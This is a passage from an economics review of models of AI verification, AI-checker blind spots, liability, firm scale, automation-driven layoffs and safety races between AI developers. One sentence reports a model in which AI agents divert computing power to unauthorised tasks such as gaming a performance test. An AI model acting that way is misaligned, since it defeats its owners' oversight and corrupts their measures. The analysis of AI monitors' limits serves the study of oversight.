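Early commentary on the model was friendly, with Clark (2026) calling it a "fun paper" in *Import AI 447*. The interviewer in Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives* objected that checking tools are new technology that someone also has to check. Catalini agreed that they can add risks, but replied that a good tool works like a cockpit, condensing complicated behaviour into a few signals that a person can audit. In a numerical example from Gan and Gan, an organisation with the best automated checker catches 99.3% of errors, but when the checker first breaks down, its staff catch only 21.5% because they have stopped practising.

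### Checking a random sample

A checker who examines a random sample also learns about the output that nobody examined. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance that 300 random items would all be correct would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a checker who finds no errors in 300 random items can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, whether the AI produced a hundred thousand items or ten billion.

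Catalini and colleagues discuss sampling but leave it out of their formal model. They expect firms to rely on it, yet still count output beyond the checkers' capacity as unverified. This makes sense if the purpose of checking is to correct every error, since errors outside the sample remain. But a firm deciding whether to keep using an AI system may need only its error rate, which it can estimate from a sample, so human time would no longer be the limit.

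However, a constant error rate means more errors as output grows. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a review agency that receives three times as many applications and halves its error rate, yet approves 50% more harmful ones. Suppose a firm produces 100,000 items and will tolerate 1,000 errors. If output doubles every year, the firm has to prove a lower error rate each year, and the sample it needs grows from 300 to about 9,600 after five years, staying at about 0.3% of output. Checkers who could examine everything at the start, and whose capacity grows by 5% a year, could examine the required sample for about nine years.

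Small samples usually miss rare disasters. If one item in a million is catastrophic, a sample of 300 has a 0.03% chance of including one, and ruling out that rate takes about three million items with no catastrophe among them. Checkers can also miss errors in the items they examine. If they miss half, they need to check about 600 items without finding an error, instead of 300, to show that the error rate is below 1%. Inspectors are especially likely to miss rare faults. Sampling also doesn't shorten the wait for results, so a sample of 300 start-up investments may still take ten years to judge.

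A firm could check the outputs the AI is least confident about instead of sampling at random. This works only if the AI's confidence matches its accuracy, which is harder to measure than accuracy. *The Verification Tax* (2026) estimates that an audit using a test of about 14,000 questions can measure accuracy to within about 0.6 percentage points, but the match between confidence and accuracy only to within about 2.8 points.

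### Letting AI check AI

In the paper's model, a firm pays for a human check or an AI check, whichever is cheaper, and the price of an AI check falls as computing power grows. Eventually firms can afford to check everything. Catalini and colleagues call the resulting confidence false, because AI systems with similar designs and training share blind spots, so the checker accepts the plausible mistakes that the first system made.

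Suppose an AI system gets 1% of outputs wrong, and an AI checker misses a random tenth of the errors. One checker leaves errors in 0.1% of outputs, and a second independent checker reduces this to 0.01%. But if half of the original errors lie in a blind spot that all the systems share, one checker leaves errors in 0.55% of outputs and two leave them in 0.505%. Adding more checkers cannot bring the rate below 0.5%. How much AI checking helps therefore depends mainly on how far the blind spots overlap. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) found that combining several AI checkers greatly reduced the remaining errors but was expensive, because every checker has to examine every output.

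To represent shared blind spots, Catalini and colleagues multiply the drift rate η by a penalty κ, which they assume is much larger than 1 and do not estimate. Their alignment equation then multiplies both by the gap. If AI checking has closed the gap, the penalty has no effect, so their conclusion holds only if the gap counts human checking alone. But the equation then implies that AI checking always makes alignment worse than no checking at all. That could happen if false confidence led firms to deploy more AI or cut human oversight, but the equation includes this effect without showing how it arises.

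People can also measure how often the AI checker is wrong by checking a sample of its verdicts. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that, when human labour is expensive enough, this is a cheaper way to estimate an error rate than having people check a sample of the original output. The exception is when the AI checker is so unreliable that correcting for its mistakes takes more human work than it saves.

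### Making deployers pay for the harm

The paper also models liability, as a price ℓ that the deployer pays for each unit of X. The firm chooses the checking budget B that minimises

C(B) + ℓ(1 − τ)(1 − s)L,

where C(B) is its spending on checks and a larger B raises s. If ℓ is zero, the firm spends as little as it can. A higher ℓ or more AI labour makes a larger budget worthwhile, while better alignment makes a smaller one enough.

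This calculation treats the amount of AI labour as fixed, but a liable firm could also give tasks back to people. In the earlier example, a check costs 2i and using a person costs 1. Suppose AI now costs almost nothing, human work needs no check, and every unchecked task carries the same expected liability. The firm then chooses the cheapest option for each task.

| Expected liability per unchecked task | AI with a human check | Unchecked AI | People do the task |
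|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 45% | 55% | 0% |
| More than 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% |

When liability rises above the wage, the share of tasks that people do or check jumps from half to all. If the harm varied between tasks, the change would be gradual. When liability is below the wage, even a firm that pays for all the harm it causes leaves much of its AI output unchecked, because many checks cost more than the harm they would prevent.

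Liability works only if a court can trace the harm and the deployer can still pay when the harm appears, perhaps years later. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect a few firms with large reserves to dominate, selling guaranteed results rather than AI services. People would then check more of the output, but these few firms would decide what is safe enough to use.

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), extra checking alone may not make people better off, but moving some spending from AI capacity to checking can. The paper models AI agents that divert computing power to tasks their owners never authorised, such as gaming a performance test. This diversion raises the risk of an economy-wide loss, which no single firm takes into account. If all firms spend more on checking, their agents do more useful work, which raises demand for labour and therefore wages.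 Higher wages make the agents' useful work less profitable, which partly undoes the benefit. Unlike the core equations of Catalini, Hui and Wu, this model can produce either a good or a bad outcome from the same starting conditions.

Neither model is based on measured values. Catalini and colleagues do not calibrate theirs. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible numbers, and their central estimates implied little diversion for now.

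Liability also covers only harm that someone can put a price on. A court can estimate the damage from a collapsed bridge, but it would struggle to do so when officials gradually stop understanding the rules they administer. A deployer that doesn't have to pay for this loss of understanding has no financial reason to prevent it.

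## Returns to scale in AI-run firms: a model of AI that cuts coordination costs

In the models of Bastani and Cachon and of Catalini, Hui and Wu, the price of AI per task doesn't depend on the size of the firm using it. If AI becomes cheaper to use as a firm grows, lower costs bring in customers, and the extra customers lower costs further. Human-run activities that are cheaper than AI at first could later lose the market.

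Returns to scale describe how output changes when a firm increases all its inputs in the same proportion. If doubling every input doubles output, returns are constant. They are increasing if output more than doubles and decreasing if it less than doubles. At fixed input prices, increasing returns mean that the cost per unit falls as the firm grows. If output is proportional to inputs raised to the power g, the single number g summarises the returns to scale. Doubling the inputs then multiplies output by about 2.3 when g is 1.2 and by about 1.5 when g is 0.6.

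### Why AI-run firms might gain from size

A developer trains a model once and can then run many copies of it. *AI and the Economy* (2026) argues that the high upfront cost of training and the low cost per use favour large firms. The training cost plays the same role as the fixed cost of oversight in the baseline. Copies can also share what they learn. When one copy makes a mistake, the developer can correct all of them, so a firm with more customers may find and fix mistakes sooner.

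*Organizing Intelligence* (2026), by Alex Imas, Andrew Koh and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, argues that coordination may also be easier among AI agents than among people. A person who hands over work has to summarise it and loses details, and colleagues have their own careers to consider. Copies of one model can pass on an entire codebase or chain of reasoning and work towards the same objective.

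Several things could limit these gains. A growing firm may push up the price of computing power or electricity, a regulator may restrict its size, or it may run out of customers. Imas and colleagues also mention competition among AI providers and rigid supply contracts. The savings from copying go to whoever owns the model, and a firm that rents it may pay the same price per task at any size.

### Farach's model of cheaper coordination

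Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, models a firm of managers and workers, with a newsroom of editors and reporters as the example. Agent capital, K, is AI that reduces the effort of coordinating people. Each team member takes up a fraction

c = c₀ / (1 + γK)

of the manager's time, where c₀ is the fraction without AI and γ is how effectively AI reduces it. A manager can therefore coordinate at most 1/c workers, which is called the span of control. With c₀ = 0.3 and γ = 1, an editor can coordinate about 3 reporters without AI and 20 when K = 5.

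When each manager can supervise more people, a firm needs fewer layers of management. By Farach's formulas, 400 reporters need about 171 managers in five layers if each manager supervises 3.3 people, but only 21 managers in two layers if each supervises 20. Far fewer people then run the newsroom, even though nobody in it has handed a decision to AI.

A team of n equally skilled workers produces

(n / (1 + cn))^0.65.

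If the firm doubles only its number of teams, output doubles, so returns to adding people are constant. If it also doubles K, its agent capital, output more than doubles. For teams of three, with K rising from 1 to 2, output is about 2.15 times as large. The model therefore has increasing returns to scale, because every manager can use all of K without leaving less for the others. Farach doesn't give K a price. A firm that pays for K once, as with software it builds itself, would gain from being large, but one that pays a licence fee for each manager would not.

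A parameter β determines whether the gains spread or concentrate. A manager with skill s, between 0 and 1, gets the benefit of K × s^β. When K = 10 and β = 0.2, a manager with skill 0.5 can coordinate 32 workers, close to the best manager's 37. When β = 3, the same manager can coordinate only 7 or 8, while the best still coordinates 37. Another parameter, δ, sets how many new tasks become worthwhile as coordination gets cheaper.

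Farach simulated a firm with 20 managers and 400 available workers. Without AI, the managers could coordinate only 67 of the workers, and the average manager earned 1.8 times as much as the average employed worker. The table shows the results at K = 10. Its Gini coefficient measures pay inequality among managers, from 0 (equal pay) to 1 (one manager gets everything).

| Farach's name for the case | β | δ | Workers with jobs | Manager's pay relative to worker's | Gini among managers |
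|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle Compression | 0.2 | 0 | 200 | 5.4 | 0.14 |
| Rising Tide | 0.2 | 0.3 | 400 | 10.8 | 0.27 |
| Winner Takes All | 3 | 0 | 200 | 5.4 | 0.38 |
| Creative Destruction | 3 | 0.3 | 250 | 6.7 | 0.40 |

Inequality across all 420 people falls in every case, because workers who had no pay get jobs. This result depends on most of the workforce being idle at the start, and Farach acknowledges that it would disappear in an economy with full employment. The pay gap widens because the model gives each manager 35% of the team's output, however large the team.

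The simulation covers a single firm with no competitors, so it can't show whether large firms would drive out small ones. It also measures pay and jobs rather than control. But Farach suggests that the same equations could describe a person directing AI agents, where the span is the number of agents one person can direct effectively. This version bears more directly on human influence. Farach notes that checking and auditing may keep c above zero. If c can't fall below 0.05, one person can direct at most 20 agents however good the AI becomes, and a firm that wants more agents has to hire more people or leave some agents undirected.

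### When one AI-run firm takes the market

Imas and colleagues do model competition between firms. In their main example, a firm with m workers, who may be people or AI agents, has

output per worker = L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1 + m)^(k−1).

L is the workers' competence at the tasks themselves. The middle term is the benefit of dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last term depends on k, which measures how well the workers coordinate. When k is below 1, this term shrinks as the firm grows, so output per worker peaks at a size of 1.75/(1 − k) − 1.

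| Coordination, k | Best firm size |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 16 or 17 |
| 0.95 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Greater competence at tasks raises a firm's output at every size but doesn't change its best size. AI that is excellent at tasks but poor at coordination would therefore lead to small, very productive firms.

In a very large firm, output grows roughly in proportion to m^k, so k is also the returns exponent g. Imas and colleagues prove that when AI's exponent is below 1, each firm's share of the market shrinks towards zero as the market grows. When it is above 1, almost all output comes from firms about as large as the market. In a small market, demand is too limited for firms to gain much advantage from size. In their example with k above 1, one AI-run firm supplies the large market, while all twelve human specialists keep their jobs in the small one.

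However, people can lose their jobs well before k reaches 1. In another example, k rises gradually from 0.80 as AI's coordination improves. At about 0.85, AI-run firms become cheaper than human-run firms paying the lowest wage that people will accept, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once. The best size for an AI-run firm at that point is only about 11 agents, so many small AI-run firms replace the human-run firms even though returns to scale are still decreasing.

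Market concentration is a poor measure of human influence because people could still make the decisions in a single giant firm, while thousands of tiny AI-run firms could have nobody in charge. *The Headless Firm* (2026) predicts something closer to the second outcome. It argues that AI agents could make coordination costs grow with the number of tasks instead of the number of connections between components, so work could be split among many specialised agents.

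### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In early measurements, AI's returns exponent is well below 1. Imas and colleagues cite experiments by Ord in which output grew with the number of agents to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling the agents raised output by about 40% to 60%. They caution that these figures leave out the value of finishing sooner, which is a main reason to use many agents. They also cite Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, who attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination among agents and the rest mainly to what a single agent can do over a long task.

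Changes in firms fit this picture. Kim and Koning, cited by Imas and colleagues, found that start-ups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than others founded at the same time. Farach cites a study by Ewens and Giroud of more than 3,100 US public companies, which found that companies removed layers of management after adopting AI. *AI and the Economy* describes an extreme case, Medvi, a telehealth start-up with two employees that was reportedly on course for about $1.8 billion in annual revenue.

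These findings show that some firms need fewer people, but not that their unit costs fall as they grow. For example, a company with two employees may buy most of its services from other firms. The exponent could also change quickly as developers train agents to work together. It describes teams of agents, so it does not measure the savings from spreading a model's training cost over more users.

### When every firm can rent the same AI

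*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) removes the advantage of size by assuming that all firms rent the same AI at the same price and have no fixed costs. Computing power is limited, but there is more than enough to pair AI with every person, so human time is the scarcer resource.

In the model, each job involves a problem of random difficulty. A person with knowledge z can solve a fraction z of problems. Workers take on the jobs and pass the problems they can't solve to a more knowledgeable solver, who spends a fraction h of their time on each request. A solver can therefore support 1/(h(1 − z)) workers with knowledge z. If h is 0.5, a solver can support 2 workers who can't solve any problems alone, or 10 who can each solve 80% of them.

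The results depend on whether AI can do jobs by itself (autonomous AI) or can only advise people (advisory AI). Suppose AI can solve 85% of problems, h is 0.5, and people's knowledge is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With autonomous AI, computing power rents for 0.85, because an AI agent produces that much alone. With advisory AI, some computing power stands idle, so its rent falls to zero. The least knowledgeable person earns about 0.36 without AI, 0.43 with autonomous AI and 0.85 with advisory AI. Highly knowledgeable people do better with autonomous AI, because they can supervise many AI workers.

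Total output is higher with autonomous AI, so a country that restricts AI to advice produces less. The restriction keeps a person in every job, but a worker who can't solve a problem may also be unable to tell whether the AI's solution is right. In a 2024 version of the paper, Ide and Talamàs find that autonomous AI makes firms smaller if it has only a typical worker's knowledge, and larger if it has a solver's knowledge. Firms can therefore grow or shrink without any economies of scale in AI.

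People keep their jobs in the main model because there is more work than people and AI together can do. Ide and Talamàs also consider a case with so much computing power that the work runs out. Everyone less knowledgeable than the AI then becomes unemployed, and the only people still employed are those who can solve problems that the AI can't.

### How early history can decide the outcome

When returns are increasing, the option that gets ahead early may win even if it isn't the better one. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models people who choose in turn between two technologies. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, and nobody switches later.

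The model can also describe firms choosing between human-run and AI-run production. Suppose that, before counting other adopters, half the firms value human-run production 39 units more than AI-run production, and the other half have the opposite preference. Each earlier adopter of an option adds 2 units to its value. Once AI-run production is 20 adopters ahead, its lead is worth 40 units, so even firms that would otherwise keep people in charge choose AI. Each new adopter widens the lead, so every later firm chooses AI too, which is called lock-in. If firms arrive in random order and neither option starts ahead, each has a 50% chance of winning, and lock-in takes 400 adopters on average. If human-run production starts 10 adopters ahead, its chance of winning rises to 75%.

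A head start matters this much only if firms' preferences are evenly split. If 60% of firms naturally prefer AI, it gives human-run production less than a 2% chance.

Lock-in also becomes more expensive to undo. When AI-run production is 100 adopters ahead, its lead is worth 200, so a subsidy for human-run production has to exceed 161 to attract any firms, even those that prefer human-run production.

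Without the adoption effect, each firm follows its own preference and the market splits about evenly. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), which presents an earlier version of the model, notes that the technologies can also share the market if the gains from adoption level off. In the example, gains capped at 30 would never outweigh a preference worth 39.

### A worked example

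Suppose that human-run production costs 10 per unit at any scale, while AI-run production costs

12 × q^(−0.15),

where q is AI-run output relative to its starting level. These numbers are invented. Each doubling of output cuts AI's unit cost by about 10%. AI starts out 20% more expensive than people and becomes cheaper once q exceeds 1.2^(1/0.15), or about 3.4. If the market is smaller than that, human-run firms keep it. In a larger market, the outcome depends on whether someone covers AI's early losses, as an investor or a government might.

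Without the scale effect, AI's cost stays at 12 and human-run firms are always cheaper. The scale effect would disappear if computing power were AI's only cost and its price rose by about 11% each time output doubled. But if AI cost 9 at every scale, it would undercut human-run firms from the start, so increasing returns are not necessary for AI to drive them out. Increasing returns allow AI to do so even if it starts out more expensive, and they keep widening the cost gap after AI becomes cheaper.

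A cap on the scale effect protects human-run firms only if it comes early enough. If costs stop falling at q = 3, AI still costs 10.18 per unit and human-run firms remain cheaper. If they stop falling at q = 10, AI costs 8.50 per unit, and human-run firms survive only if customers will pay 1.50 more per unit for human control.

Now suppose that human-run firms can rent the same AI at cost and pay people 1 per unit to check its output. They do this once AI costs less than 9, at about q = 6.8. The table shows how much more per unit customers must then pay to keep human-run firms in business.

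| AI-run output, q | AI-run unit cost | Extra payment if human-run firms can't use AI | Extra payment if they rent AI and check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 6.01 | 3.99 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 4.26 | 5.74 | 1.00 |

Human-run firms that lack access to AI need customers who will pay more and more for human control. If they have access, they also benefit from AI's scale, and their disadvantage stays at the oversight cost per unit.

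This protection depends on the AI provider charging everyone the same price. If the provider also sells the finished product, it could charge its human-run rivals more. At q = 100, its own cost is 6.01, but if it charges rivals 9 or more, they are no better off than without AI. Competition among providers or a rule requiring equal access could prevent this.

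## Competition with a shared market: Falk and Tsoukalas's layoff model

Human-run firms can lose a market to a rival that undercuts them with cheaper AI. *The AI Layoff Trap*, a March 2026 paper by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas, instead models identical firms that share sales equally. Each firm still automates more work than is good for the group, because the workers they lay off were also their customers.

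### The gain and loss from automating one task

A sector has N firms, each with the same number of tasks. A worker does a task for a wage w and AI does it at a cost c, so automation saves s = w − c per task. Firms also pay to fit AI into their work, a cost called integration friction. Once a firm has automated a share α of its tasks, automating one more costs an extra k × α.

Laid-off workers recover a share η of their lost wages through new jobs, benefits or severance pay. Workers spend a share λ of their income on the sector's products. Each automated task therefore removes demand of

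ℓ = λ(1 − η)w.

The values below come from an illustration in the paper and are not estimates.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of firms | 7 |
| w | Wage per task | 1 |
| c | Cost of AI per task | 0.3 |
| s | Saving per automated task | 0.7 |
| k | Integration friction | 1 |
| λ | Share of income that workers spend in the sector | 0.5 |
| η | Share of lost wages that workers recover | 0.3 |
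| ℓ | Demand lost per automated task | 0.35 |

A firm that automates a task keeps the whole saving of 0.70. The sector loses 0.35 in sales, but the firm bears only a seventh of this, or 0.05. Its gain before friction is therefore 0.65, and it keeps automating until friction reaches that level, at 65% of its tasks. The seven firms together bear the full loss, so their joint profit is highest when friction reaches 0.70 − 0.35 = 0.35, at 35% of tasks.

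The general result follows from the change in a firm's profit per task, compared with a sector that has no automation:

sα − ℓā − kα²/2,

where ā is the average automated share across all firms. When one firm raises α slightly, ā rises by only 1/N as much, so the firm's extra profit is s − ℓ/N − kα. Setting this to zero gives the share that each firm chooses:

(s − ℓ/N) / k.

If all the firms move together, ā rises as fast as α, and the share that maximises joint profit is

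(s − ℓ) / k.

The gap between the two shares is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, or 30 percentage points in the example. These formulas hold as long as both shares are between 0 and 100%.

The next table shows how one firm's profit changes, per 100 tasks, depending on what it and the other six do.

| | Others automate 35% | Others automate 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Firm automates 35% | +6.1 | −2.9 |
| Firm automates 65% | +10.6 | +1.6 |

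Automating 65% pays better in both columns, so all seven firms do it and each gains 1.6 instead of 6.1. Workers' total income falls to 54.5% of its original level, compared with 75.5% if the firms had stopped at 35%. Managers who understand this still have no reason to automate less, because a firm's best choice doesn't depend on what its rivals do. In a statement quoted in HCAMag's *How does the 'AI layoff trap' hurt your business?*, Tsoukalas said, "Every firm feels a tiny pinch". No firm bears the full effect of its own layoffs.

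### More competitors widen the gap

| Number of firms | Share each firm automates | Best share for joint profit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% | 0 points |
| 2 | 52.5% | 35% | 17.5 points |
| 7 | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| 100 | 69.7% | 35% | 34.7 points |

A single firm loses all the demand that its layoffs destroy, so it stops laying off workers at the joint optimum. Firms in a crowded industry ignore almost all of this lost demand. Falk and Tsoukalas therefore expect the problem to be worst in fragmented industries that use very capable AI, rather than among dominant technology companies. The result requires a market large enough that each firm's own layoffs hardly affect its sales, but it doesn't require a winner-take-all prize.

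An agreement among some of the firms helps only partly. If four of the seven maximise their combined profit, they automate 50% of their work and the other three stay at 65%. Even six firms acting together would automate 40%. Each member also earns more by breaking the agreement, and the others can't easily observe how much of its work it has automated.

### Changing the other assumptions

If laid-off workers recover all their lost wages, ℓ is zero and the gap closes, with both the firms' choice and the joint optimum at 70%. If they move into better-paid jobs and recover 120%, the gap reverses. Firms then automate 71%, although 80% would maximise joint profit, because each firm receives only a seventh of the extra demand it creates. Income replacement closes the gap by raising the joint optimum, and it saves no jobs in the model, because firms automate more than the original 65% in both cases.

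Falk and Tsoukalas cite research showing that laid-off workers suffer large, lasting earnings losses, and they expect workers to recover less than 100% of their lost income. But a sector's sales depend on what all workers earn, including people in newly created jobs. The Tax Foundation, arguing in Fortune (2026) against special taxes on AI, points out that labour's share of income has long been stable despite earlier labour-saving technology. That suggests workers as a group eventually recovered the lost income, though perhaps too slowly to help the firms that lost sales.

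Lowering integration friction, k, first widens the gap and then closes it. Reducing k from 1 to 0.65 widens the gap to 46 points, because firms automate everything while the joint optimum is only 54%. At 0.35 or below the gap disappears, since full automation is then also best for the firms jointly. With no friction, the trap exists only if automating a task removes more demand than it saves in costs. For example, if AI costs 0.8 instead of 0.3, automating a task saves 0.2 but still removes 0.35 of demand. With seven firms, each bears only 0.05 of the lost demand from a task it automates, so all seven automate everything, and each ends up 15 worse off per 100 tasks than if nobody had automated.

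Wages might fall as layoffs spread, which makes workers cheaper and automation less attractive. In a numerical example from the paper, the wage drops by 0.05 for every 10 percentage points of automation. Firms then automate 44% of tasks, compared with a joint optimum of 26%. More people keep their jobs than with a fixed wage, but each job pays 22% less, and workers' total income still falls to about 54% of its original level.

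New firms can enter if they expect to cover the cost of entry. Each one widens the gap, so entry usually makes matters worse. Falk and Tsoukalas tried many parameter values for which automation destroys more demand than it saves in costs. In more than 94% of the cases that met their conditions, enough firms entered for over-automation to occur. There is one exception, which arises only when there is no friction. Suppose AI saves 0.2 per task but removes 0.7 of demand. Three firms would automate nothing, but if a fourth entered, all four would automate fully. If the fourth firm could not then recover its entry cost, it stays out, and the other three keep their workers and earn unusually high profits.

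Cheaper or more productive AI doesn't solve the problem either. If AI cost nothing, firms would automate 95% of tasks and the joint optimum would be 65%, so the gap would stay at 30 points. If AI instead produces more than a worker does, each firm automates further to take sales from its rivals, but because they all do this, no firm's market share changes. If AI produces 10% more per task and customers from outside the sector's workforce spend 10 for every 7 tasks, firms automate about 78%, while the joint optimum remains 35%.

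### Why a tax closes the gap and basic income doesn't

A firm in the example ignores the 0.30 of demand that each automated task takes from its six rivals. A tax of 0.30 per automated task makes the firm pay for it. The gain before friction drops from 0.65 to 0.35, so the firm stops at 35%. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm that a decision imposes on others. The general formula is

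tax per automated task = ℓ(1 − 1/N).

An imprecise tax would still help, because the lost joint profit rises with the square of the gap. A tax of 0.15, half the right size, would recover three-quarters of that profit if the government returned the revenue to the firms.

The tax leaves firms worse off unless they get some of the revenue back. At the joint optimum, each firm gains 6.1 per 100 tasks but pays 10.5 in tax. A rebate that doesn't depend on how much the firm automates would restore the full 6.1, but Falk and Tsoukalas prefer to spend the revenue on laid-off workers, through wage insurance or retraining. The government would also have to measure how much each firm has automated. Firms might move the work abroad, so Falk and Tsoukalas discuss border charges like those in carbon policy.

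In the model, basic income adds a fixed amount to demand. Everyone receives the same payment whether or not they have a job, so a firm's sales rise by the same amount however many people it lays off. The first automated task still brings a gain of 0.65, and the firm still stops automating at 65%. With free entry, the extra demand attracts more firms and can widen the gap.

A tax on profits fails for a similar reason. A 20% tax takes the same share of profit at every level of automation, so the most profitable level doesn't change. Giving workers a share of the profits does more, because part of the money returns as sales. But even if workers received all the profit, firms would automate 61%. No firm would share its profits voluntarily, since each unit it gives away brings back only 0.07 in sales.

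Scott Santens, who campaigns for basic income, objects in Forward Future that the conclusion about basic income is built into the assumption. He argues that an income floor would let people retrain, start businesses or hold out for a good job, and so recover a larger share of their lost wages. Falk and Tsoukalas caution that their result does not cover every kind of basic income. If Santens is right about how people respond, basic income does narrow the gap. Raising income replacement from 30% to 50% reduces the gap from 30 points to about 21, though firms then automate slightly more, at about 66%. Santens would welcome that outcome because he wants fast automation with widely shared gains. He cites a study that found Alaska's annual dividend to residents had no effect on overall employment, but this doesn't show that a dividend helps laid-off workers recover their earnings.

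Santens also thinks that people with a secure income would pay extra for human-made goods. The model excludes this preference by treating human and AI output as identical. Such a preference would directly reduce the gain from automation. Buyers in the computer-game experiment described earlier showed no sign of it, but that experiment did not test goods such as live music or handmade furniture.

His argument that a tax and a basic income work together is stronger. If a government collects the 10.5 per 100 tasks and pays it to workers as a basic income, at a level fixed in advance, workers' total income is 86% of its original level, compared with 54.5% under neither policy. If workers spend half the payment in the sector, each firm gains 0.9 per 100 tasks, less than the 1.6 it would earn without the tax.

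### Where the saved money goes

In the basic model, money that firms save on wages never comes back as sales, because owners buy nothing from the sector. In an article on Finviz, a commentator named MacDonell disputes a similar scenario by Citrini Research, which Falk and Tsoukalas cite. MacDonell argues that income from production always goes to someone, who will probably spend or invest it, and that the US Federal Reserve could cut interest rates if demand fell. The objection also applies to Falk and Tsoukalas's model.

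Their own extension partly answers it. Before integration costs, each automated task removes 0.35 of workers' spending and gives owners 0.70, so owners who spend half of that in the sector replace the entire loss. With integration costs, the seven firms still automate about 61% of tasks, and the joint optimum is still 35%. The gap remains because these costs reduce owners' profits and therefore their spending at every firm. But the costs are also income for the engineers and consultants who do the integration and for the companies that sell the AI, and the model leaves out any spending they do in the sector.

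The objection matters more for the whole economy than for one sector. For example, owners of a restaurant chain may spend their profits on houses or shares, so restaurants still lose customers. Falk and Tsoukalas argue that modeling a single sector understates the problem because laid-off workers cut their spending in every sector, but owners and AI suppliers also spend across sectors. Total demand falls only if owners and suppliers save more of the money than the workers did and neither investment nor lower interest rates make up the difference.

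Investment may be doing more than that now. In *Monetary Policy During Technological Transformation*, Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026) estimate a model in which firms must invest heavily before a new technology makes them more productive, and this initial boom raises total demand and inflation. In their data on large US banks, investment credit since early 2023 has grown about 6% more for firms in industries that supply the AI build-out than for other borrowers at the same bank, which fits the model. Falk and Tsoukalas's model has a single period, so it can't represent a boom followed by a slump.

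Investment also doesn't restore the consumer market. According to Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, large-scale automation would raise investment's share of output and shrink consumers' share, which could deprive AI innovation of its returns. This would slow automation, an effect the layoff model lacks because its cost of AI is fixed.

The model's count of losses also leaves out falling prices. When firms automate 65% of tasks in the example, spending on the sector drops by about 12% but output stays the same, so the price also drops by about 12%. Everyone who buys the product, including the workers, gains from the lower price. The claim that over-automation harms both workers and owners is based on wages and profits measured in money, and Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that this measure understates gains in real consumption when AI is more productive.

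They suggest looking in customer support, software services and banks' back offices for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, since cost-cutting technology normally raises profits. They don't claim that this has happened yet. The test could miss the problem, though, because profits in the example end up slightly higher than before AI, even though firms have automated far more than is good for them as a group.

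### From jobs to control

Falk and Tsoukalas model jobs and profits, so a conclusion about control requires a further assumption about who makes the decisions once AI does the work. If the automated tasks are packing boxes and typing invoices, managers may run the firm much as before. But if every automated task includes a decision that nobody checks, people run only 35% of the sector's activity, instead of the 65% that would maximise joint profit.

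Even with that assumption, the gap is a poor measure of lost influence because it measures wasted profit. Full income replacement closes the gap while AI still does 70% of the tasks. A monopoly also has no gap and keeps more people in work than seven competitors do, but its owner alone decides what the whole sector does. A generous transfer could preserve workers' influence as consumers without returning any decisions at work to people.

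John Ganz, writing in Unpopular Front, comes closer to the question of control. He reads the model as a version of Marx's idea that competition forces firms into choices that damage the system they depend on. He finds a tax too mild a response, although in the model the right tax is sufficient. He disagrees about who should decide how fast to automate and what happens to displaced workers. He wants society to coordinate investment in automation, whereas a tax changes the price of automating and leaves the decision to each firm.

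The model also can't show whether a loss of jobs, or of control, would last. Falk and Tsoukalas note that investments in AI are hard to reverse, but their equations contain no later period in which a firm could rehire. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) adds that possibility to a related model of local services, where firms occasionally get a chance to pay to switch between automating and keeping a team of workers. Each team's wages support the market for the others, so high employment can sustain itself once the sector reaches it. The paper proposes charging automated firms and paying the money to those that keep their teams, until every firm has a team again. Where firms' expectations could still lead to more than one outcome, the government would also have to convince them that employment will recover.

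The best plan depends on how much of the workforce remains. Above an upper threshold, it is to rebuild teams at every opportunity. Between the upper threshold and a lower one, it is to preserve the existing teams. Below the lower threshold, it is to let automation continue, because too few teams are left to repay the cost of rebuilding.

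## Winner-take-all competition: the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

Rival firms split the market equally in Falk and Tsoukalas's model, but in winner-take-all competition the leader gets the whole prize, so it can be worth taking a large risk to gain a small lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race to build the first very powerful AI. Teams can move faster by taking fewer safety precautions, but a careless winner may cause a disaster for everyone.

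### The race between two teams

Each team has a capability c, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Teams don't care who wins when e = 0, while losing is as bad as a disaster when e = 1, which is the winner-take-all case.

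Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the more capable one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake only with a safety level just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ, while conceding is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking therefore pays if

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which means s > Δ/e.

To stay ahead, the leader keeps its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if its lead is larger than e. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80% when e = 1 and 60% when e = 0.5. Averaged over all possible leads, the chance of disaster is

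e/µ − e²/(3µ²),

as long as µ is at least e.

Now suppose that none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth e × s. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance at

s = µ/(en),

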